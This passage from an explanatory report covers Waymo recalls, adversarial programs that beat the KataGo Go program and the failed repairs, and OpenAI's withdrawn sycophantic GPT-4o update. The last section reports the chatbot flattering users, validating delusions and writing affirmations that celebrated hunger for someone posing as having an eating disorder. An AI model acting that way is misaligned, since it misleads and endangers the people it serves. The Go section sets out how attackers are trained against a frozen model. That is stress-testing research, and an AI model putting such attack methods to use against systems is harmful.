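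According to the recall report, the software in the May incidents may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. For example, a car might recognise the cones closing off a lane but swerve into it anyway because it treats a slow lorry as the greater danger. The report does not specify how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

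Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo addressed both causes by installing software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

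The remedy did not last. Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 9 November, three more cars drove into active road works on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

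California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). The department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents followed the restrictions and corrections Waymo had made after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

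On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, including one for the closed lanes. Waymo described the circumstances as unusual and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). No one had reported a collision or injury from these incidents. It is not clear whether the June software left part of the original fault in place or whether the cars were entering closed lanes for a different reason.

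The other recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo car followed the officer's directions at first, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The software apparently treated the instruction as over once it could no longer detect the officer. Uber's software made a similar mistake when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions because its label for her had changed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

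### Failing to see a hazard and ranking it too low

In each of these incidents a car went where it should not have, but the failures occurred at different stages of the software's processing.

| Incident | Did the software recognise the hazard? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | It put clearing the way for a priority vehicle above waiting |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | It was unsure and asked | A remote worker gave the wrong answer |
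| Flood, 20 April 2026 | Yes | It slowed the car instead of stopping it |
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | No | It did not recognise the closure signs |
| Bay Area lane closures, May 2026 | Not in every case, or not at all | It missed the construction zone, ranked another hazard above it, or both |
| Officer directing traffic | Yes, at first | It stopped following the instruction when something hid the officer |

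Recognition faults and ranking faults need different tests. A developer can check recognition by showing the software thousands of labelled pictures of cones, floods and buses. Such a check would have missed the school bus fault, because the cars detected the bus. To find a ranking fault, a tester needs a scene with two conflicting demands, such as a stopped bus and a car that seems to be in its way. Thinking of such a conflict is harder than thinking of either demand alone.

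More training pictures are also the wrong remedy for a ranking fault. Better recognition could even have made the school bus fault worse, if the car had identified priority vehicles more reliably and so moved out of their way more often. Simply raising the rank of one hazard can create the opposite fault. A car that never enters a coned-off lane may brake hard in front of a lorry when the closed lane is the only safe escape.

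Waymo had good reason to expect the hazard in all but one of the incidents in the table. The most likely exception is the remote worker's mistake, though the company knew that people make errors. But Waymo seems not to have considered, or not tested enough, how its own features, staff and restrictions would work together when the hazard occurred.

### Keeping the cars out of trouble

Narrowing the operating domain is useful because engineers can do it before they understand a fault. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood and one day after the Bay Area incidents, but its cars did not begin receiving the school bus update until more than six weeks after the first known case. NHTSA recorded the freeway restriction as the interim remedy for road works while Waymo prepared new software.

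The method depends on knowing where the hazard will be. A company can exclude freeways completely, since they are on the map. Excluding flooded roads is less certain, because it requires a forecast of which roads will flood. Road works fall in between, because contractors announce planned works but emergency repairs can close a lane without notice.

A restriction also leaves the fault in the software, so when Waymo lifts one, safety depends on what it has repaired in the meantime. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, May and November 2026. Both times it resumed freeway driving between those restrictions, more of its cars ended up in closed lanes. The second return lasted longer than the first, and the incidents Rivers reports began more than three months after it started, so a few weeks without incidents would not have proved that the June repair had worked.

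Waymo could easily have avoided school buses, since they run at known hours. Austin's school district asked the company to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment".

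Waymo has a reasonable case on overall safety. If its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, taking them off the road for more than eight hours a day could make the streets more dangerous, because many passengers would travel with human drivers instead. But an average over all kinds of driving doesn't show how the cars behave near children getting on and off buses, which is what matters for Austin, and Waymo's cars had a known problem there.

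### A good average and a shared fault

Waymo's crash record is strong on average. In December 2025 its chief safety officer said that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92%. In a study published in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, Waymo's researchers also found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. By September 2026, according to Rivers, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

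Insurance claims support the same conclusion. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The comparison is useful because Swiss Re has its own records of human drivers, but it is not fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage and its staff helped write the study.

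Both studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars were much safer than human drivers on city streets during the period they cover. That period ended before the August 2025 release and before public freeway rides, so the studies cannot show how safely the cars drive on freeways or whether a later release made them worse at a particular task.

Even an up-to-date crash rate would leave out most of the incidents described here. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash, nor does driving through road works when the workers happen to be elsewhere. Such incidents matter because they show a risk before it causes an injury. Separately from the school bus violations, NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

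Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 school bus violations a year by all drivers. Waymo's 24 in about five months are a tiny share of that total, but its cars are also a tiny share of the traffic. These counts don't show whether Waymo or human drivers are worse, because that depends on how many violations each commits per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures.

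An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors cluster. Suppose ten vehicles pass each of 100 lane closures, and ten of those 1,000 passes end with a vehicle in the closed lane. If the vehicles have different drivers who make mistakes independently, most of the errors will happen at different closures, and workers will usually face one stray car at a time. If all the vehicles run the same software and one closure triggers a fault in it, all ten may drive into that closure. The error rate is 1% in both cases, but the second is much more dangerous for the workers at that site.

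Waymo's errors show signs of this clustering, with five cars involved on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three at one closure in November. Human errors can cluster too, as they did when five drivers passed the bus in Austin, but those drivers do not all repeat the same mistake in every other city. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles in the school bus recall had the defect.

Shared software should also make errors easier to correct. Austin had between 10,000 and 12,000 violations a year before the cameras arrived. The total has since fallen, which the district's transport director attributes to fewer repeat offenders. Each fine can change only one driver's habits, while Waymo can update its whole fleet in under two weeks. However, an incomplete fix reaches every car just as quickly.

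## Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the board game Go, researchers can test a repair whenever they like by training a new opponent to look for remaining weaknesses, whereas Waymo's repairs were tested only by the traffic its cars happened to meet. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that a program that plays like a beginner can beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in 97% of games. KataGo's developers and other researchers have since tried several repairs. The repaired programs resisted the original opponent but lost to opponents trained afterwards.

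### How a Go program learns from itself

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. A group that encloses two separate empty points is called alive and cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, and players usually leave dead groups on the board because capturing them gains nothing.

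KataGo combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network estimates the chance of winning and how promising each move is. The search follows the promising moves several turns ahead, applies the network to the positions it reaches, and uses the results to choose a move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

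KataGo learned through self-play, or playing against itself. Training adjusted the network so that its estimates of its chance of winning moved closer to the actual results, and its preferred moves moved closer to those the search had chosen. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. By 2022 the training had taken the equivalent of one graphics processor running for more than 15,000 days.

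In principle, self-play should also remove a program's weaknesses, since the program will sometimes lose to itself because of them and learn from the losses. Mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play end in a strategy no opponent can exploit. But a real program learns only from the positions its own play leads to. Anyone who expects it to beat all opponents assumes that these positions cover the ones any opponent could create.

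KataGo's designers did add some variety to its training games. Standard self-play starts every game from the empty board, but KataGo starts some games after a few random moves or from altered positions from earlier games, as *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) explains. KataGo's own network chooses the random moves, so these games probably stay fairly close to its usual play.

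### A beginner that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program to beat it. This attacker used the same kind of network and search as KataGo, with two changes. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not imitate KataGo, and it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. An untrained network loses every game against a strong opponent, which makes learning difficult, so the researchers began with early versions of KataGo. As the attacker improved, they moved on to later versions and then let KataGo search more.

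The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo had left some of the attacker's stones inside its own territory. Human players would normally remove such stones as dead, but under the scoring rules for computer Go they stopped the territory from counting. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only three of them.

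The researchers fixed this with a handwritten rule against early passing, and the attacker then lost every game. When they trained a new attacker against the fixed version, it found a more serious weakness, which it could exploit whether or not KataGo had the rule. The table shows the new attacker's results against KataGo without the rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
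|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, while the attacker used only 600. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be chance.

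The attacker is a poor player by ordinary standards. On KGS, a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games in a month and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. The attacker was at some disadvantage against people because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much.

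KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker, so the results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Matches against ordinary opponents therefore could not show how KataGo would do against the attacker.

### The circular group

In a typical game, the attacker plays badly from the start, and KataGo is well ahead within ten moves. The attacker then builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker encloses the ring from outside.

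For most of this time KataGo could save the ring and win easily, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. Instead it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from records of the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose. The method may not require great skill, since the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a successful attempt reported by a 5-kyu player, an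 ordinary club amateur.

Other Go programs had the same fault. Without more training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the attacker was predicting their moves as if it were playing KataGo. People who adapted the method did better. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and others beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Different organisations had trained these Go programs separately, whereas Waymo's cars shared a fault because they ran the same software.

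### Why more search did not remove the fault

Search can reveal the danger if it follows the right sequence of moves to the capture. If it stops sooner, it depends on the same network that misjudges the ring. The network also guides which moves the search examines, so the search may barely explore that sequence.

Wang and colleagues tested whether more search would help KataGo, using ten positions from games it had lost, each taken from its last chance to win. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits. It ranked a winning move first in two of the positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. Practical amounts of extra search therefore help.

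But those games came from an early version of the attacker. The final version, trained against KataGo with more search, set traps that took longer to play out. In games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. If a search considered three options at every turn, seeing those two extra moves would take nine times as much work. The researchers also gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

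### Training on the attacks

The obvious repair is to train the program on the positions it gets wrong. In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's creator, began using positions with circular groups as the starting points for about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games. Many of these positions were picked by hand from the attacker's games. By May 2023 the original attacker won only 6% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games with search.

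Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing as its original training. It won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but in a game the researchers published, the ring was at the side of the board instead of in the corner as before. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, which suggests that the two versions' weaknesses overlapped only partly.

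Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs play far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and beginners can quickly learn to defend against the ring.

Their second defence was a simulated arms race. Starting with a version of KataGo from before Wu's repair, they trained it against the attacker, then trained the attacker against the result, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

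The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board and so might have trouble with a large ring. The researchers trained a new program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

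| Defence | Attackers from before the defence | Attackers trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% at 256 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All the attackers in the last column won by capturing rings. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the newest attacks to its training. The researchers responded with another attacker, which beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

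The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 42% of games after the nine rounds took 26% as much computing to train as the defended program. Another attacker, trained separately with under 5% as much computing, won 81% of games when the defended program used 512 visits in its search, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The original attacker's success had carried over much better to high levels of search.

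Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work as a defense, if researchers could find attacks with less computing. Other ideas include training against a varied population of opponents and letting the program keep learning during an attack.

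### Why the repairs did not carry over

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work, KataGo's developer explained that circular groups vary enormously. The ring may be large or small, the stones inside it may be alive or dead, and it may even contain another ring. Other fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them to learn from, while rings are rare and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. An attacker who finds one or two flaws has no reason to look for more, so repairing those leaves many others. Cummings's criticism of filling gaps one at a time applies here, even though all the gaps involve circular groups.

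*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the original attack, raised the question of whether KataGo had one or two bugs that training could remove or an endless supply of flaws. The answer so far lies in between, because the repairs still left rings to fix, but most of the reliable attacks used rings.

The main exception is the "gift" attack, which beat the December 2023 KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits. It exploits a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but the rule blocks the recapture and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. According to KataGo's developer, the same shape is usually harmless in real games, and the repetition rule almost never affects which move is best. The network receives the rule as an input, but in these positions its predictions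 stay the same when the rule changes. It seems to have learned that the shape is safe, much as an image classifier might learn to identify cows by the grass around them. The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so more search fixes it more easily than it fixes the weakness involving rings.

### What is known of the internal cause

Wu suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information along a group from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would return to its starting point undetected, so the network would count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced KataGo, lists liberties among the network's inputs, but supplying them directly evidently did not prevent the mistake.

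Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal responses to pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of two stones broke the ring without changing the score, the liberties or the best move, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The clearest internal differences were in a few parts of the network's 26th layer, and the same parts changed when KataGo trained on attack positions. This is good evidence that the network responds to the ring itself, but it does not show that the network double-counts liberties. The researchers think the fault may begin in an earlier layer.

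The transformer's failure suggests that convolution is not the sole cause, but the design may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players. The original attacker, starting from 24 openings that already contained rings, beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed one in 24%. However, the researchers did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the defences in the earlier study had also performed well against old attackers. KataGo has since adopted a transformer design. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results for circular groups.

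Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only itself may settle into a way of judging groups that nothing in its games contradicts. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a card-game experiment, supports the general idea. One of its training methods had programs play fixed opponents more often and earlier versions of themselves less often. These programs did best against all four outside opponents, two of which were language models, but finished near the bottom when the trained programs played one another.

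Ju's team found that their convolutional network lost to rings even though it was trained without self-play, which complicates this explanation. The network was small, so it may have lost partly because it was weaker. But human games rarely contain such rings either, so a shortage of examples could explain both failures.

### Does a deliberate attack count?

The other cases in this report, such as a car meeting a flooded road, arose in ordinary use. Here, the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo until it found a weakness. One could therefore object that these results concern security and that we can learn little from them about unforeseen events.

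The objection is right that such losses are rare in ordinary play. KataGo had been widely used since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these faults before them. Suppose rings decide one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo loses all of those games. Its overall win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a test of 1,000 games would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault entirely. But an opponent who can create a ring in every game would beat KataGo almost every time. The attacker's 97% win rate is therefore a worst case and can't be used to estimate how often KataGo fails in normal play.

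The fault was in the programs before the attacker exploited it. The positions are legal, people can read them easily, and programs that the attacker had never played also misjudged them. Wu had noticed a couple of years earlier that several Go programs misjudged circular groups, but nobody knew that an opponent could produce them reliably. The designers had mainly overlooked the possibility that someone would aim for such positions.

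Heavy use can also uncover rare faults, but a trained attacker finds some of them sooner. Unlike most stress tests, training an attacker doesn't require anyone to suspect the weakness first. The researchers who trained this one had not heard of the problem with rings until the attacker started winning.

Ordinary matches are a poor substitute for testing against an opponent trained to exploit a program, because two programs with the same weakness will seldom expose it in each other. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes card-playing programs that were closely matched head to head, but whose results differed by 28 percentage points against opponents trained to exploit them. The researchers trained only one such opponent per program.

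The method is simplest to use in games, where a computer can easily play millions of rounds and the rules define what counts as a loss. For a driverless car, the attacker would need a simulator that accurately reproduces floods, cones and police officers, and could find only the failures that the simulator's designers had made possible.

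## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

Chatbots have no equivalent of the rules that determine who wins a game of Go, so developers have to choose a measure of whether an answer helped the user. One of the easiest to collect is whether the user liked the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' approval a bigger role in training an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. A trial before release had not exposed the fault, because the users who took part liked the answers.

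### Training from ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This teaches it to continue a document, but not to answer questions reliably, so developers train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two more stages. In one, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the next, reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, which are scored using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

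The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights matter a great deal. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model could give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal rates the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.7, while users' approval rates them 0.5 and 0.9. (These figures are invented.) The total reward is

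(1 − w) × main signal + w × users' approval

where w is the weight on approval. If w is 0.1, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.72. If w is 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.71, and training will make such answers more common. Nobody has to intend to reward flattery for this to happen.

### What OpenAI changed

The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much.

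Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Waymo's school bus fault arose in a similar way, when a change to one part of the software made another part dangerous. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Its account does not give the weights or the results of removing one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up signal.

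OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

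Some of the answers were dangerous. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT replied with lines like "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, quotes ChatGPT as telling someone "You are divine and chosen", though nobody has verified that example. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

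*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, points to people whose delusions ChatGPT was already reinforcing before the update, and argues that the update made this much worse.

### Why the update passed its tests

None of the tests OpenAI ran before releasing the update measured sycophancy. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, and their ratings and habits, compared with those of other users, suggested that they liked it.

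OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, and some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. It had to decide whether these impressions alone were reason enough to hold back the update. It released the update because the users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

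A New York Times investigation gives a less favourable account. According to the version in Khaleej Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI tested several candidate versions on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If so, staff had identified the exact fault and managers overruled them. The two versions differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, staff noticed a problem and OpenAI gave more weight to the trial results.

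### Why a larger trial would not have helped

When OpenAI decided to release the update, it implicitly assumed that people's approval of an answer shows whether it helped them. It also assumed that the existing tests covered every behaviour that mattered, so a model that did well on all of them was good.

Ratings from more users would not have corrected the first assumption. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 82% of the rated answers from the new version get a thumbs-up, compared with 80% from the old one. With 1,000 ratings for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the new version's lead could easily be luck. With 100,000 each, the standard error is about 0.18 points, and the lead is almost certainly real. OpenAI would have been more confident in releasing the flattering version, just as a developer with a larger test set of cows on grass is more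 likely to choose the background rule.

A longer trial might not have helped either. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But HH had also scored well on how often users returned, and people may keep returning to a chatbot because it flatters them.

An experiment by Hall and Hart shows that the chatbot people like most may not be the one that helps them most. In the experiment, which Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its ordinary settings. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful replies. The popular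 model had much the same effects as the affirming chatbot. People who feel they have learned more haven't necessarily done so, but thumbs-up ratings would have favoured the chatbot that made people think less.

A stress test could have exposed the fault without any trial. ELEPHANT, a published set of sycophancy tests, includes posts in which someone describes a personal conflict and asks who was in the wrong, along with versions of the same conflicts told from the other person's side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever asks.

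The full release did reveal the problem, but it gave OpenAI evidence besides ratings, including users' complaints and the ChatGPT answers they posted online. A larger trial might have produced some of the same complaints, but they would have helped only if OpenAI had been willing to give them more weight than a favourable average rating.

### A known hazard without a test

Sycophancy was a known problem before the update. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier research. Perez and colleagues had shown that chat models echo the views their users state. Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and shown that people often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". The company was also researching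 related problems, but had not included any of this work in its pre-release checks.

So OpenAI had anticipated the risk of sycophancy but had not measured it. If the Times account is right, it had even noticed the problem in this update. OpenAI may not have foreseen that several changes, each harmless on its own, would together make the model sycophantic. It also wrote that it had not seen so many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice before, where flattery can do the most damage.

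### Where the flattery comes from

Many researchers blame sycophancy on training on people's preferences. To check this, Yang and colleagues tested three fairly small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the results for one of them, OLMo 3. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| What the test counts as sycophancy | After training on text | After imitating good answers | After training on preferences | Finished model |
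|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Siding with an opinion the user has stated | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Validating the user too readily in personal matters | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before training on preferences. Across three models and three tests, that training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later rise in the table, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came in a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

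This does not refute OpenAI's explanation. Yang and colleagues studied how models first become sycophantic, whereas the April update made an existing product more sycophantic. Also, none of the models they studied was trained on thumbs-up ratings from users of a live chatbot.

Such clicks may be a particularly bad guide. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of people's choices between answers. They first judged whether each user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophantic. Overall, people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly, by 1.5 to 10.6 points. But when the user made an invalid moral claim, the margin rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for whichever answer they like. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries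 to study differences in values, people favoured the less agreeable answer to such claims by 2.3 points. Voting in Chatbot Arena is much more like clicking ChatGPT's buttons than annotating for Community Alignment is.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. In 2025, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

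Sycophancy tests have weaknesses. The table's first row shows sycophancy falling when the model learned to imitate good answers, while the other two rows show it rising, so no single score can measure all of it. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), measured sycophancy also changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and researchers often rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against human opinion.

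### OpenAI's new tests

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over a model's behaviour even if trials with users went well. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it. In early trials on live traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

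That is a large improvement, and the live figures show that it was not limited to a fixed set of test questions. But the system card does not specify whether the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test results. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that this grader detects.

Users soon complained that GPT-5 was too formal, so OpenAI made it warmer, with touches such as "Good question". In its announcement, quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Its release process in April had included no such test. The check was worth making because research cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues has found that training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic and less accurate.

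OpenAI also introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* in October 2025. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, which covers a later model, describes tests that use long simulated conversations because some problems appear only after many exchanges. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its model had better results than the previous one on emotional reliance among users under 18. These tests address the personal use that OpenAI had underestimated, although a model can flatter someone without making them dependent on it.

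### Effects on users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

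In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot ended up about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than those whose chatbot disapproved of what they had done. They also rated its answers more highly and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trains on such ratings would therefore reward answers that make people less willing to repair relationships. However, the experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group without advice, so it does not show whether sycophantic advice is worse than none.

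Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning on decisions about matters such as investments, forecasts and sharing money. Some then used a chatbot, while others decided alone. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial view than against it. Even so, people with opposite initial leanings ended up closer together if they used the chatbot than if they decided alone. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The chatbot's arguments, though slanted, still contained useful information.

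When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot even more sycophantic, its advice brought people together less, but did not push them further apart than having no advice. Their tasks were mostly economic choices, so the result provides little evidence about someone in a delusional state or a bitter family dispute. They also compared their ordinary chatbot with 102 other models from 17 companies. It was about as sycophantic as the average, and they found no sign that newer models were becoming more sycophantic.

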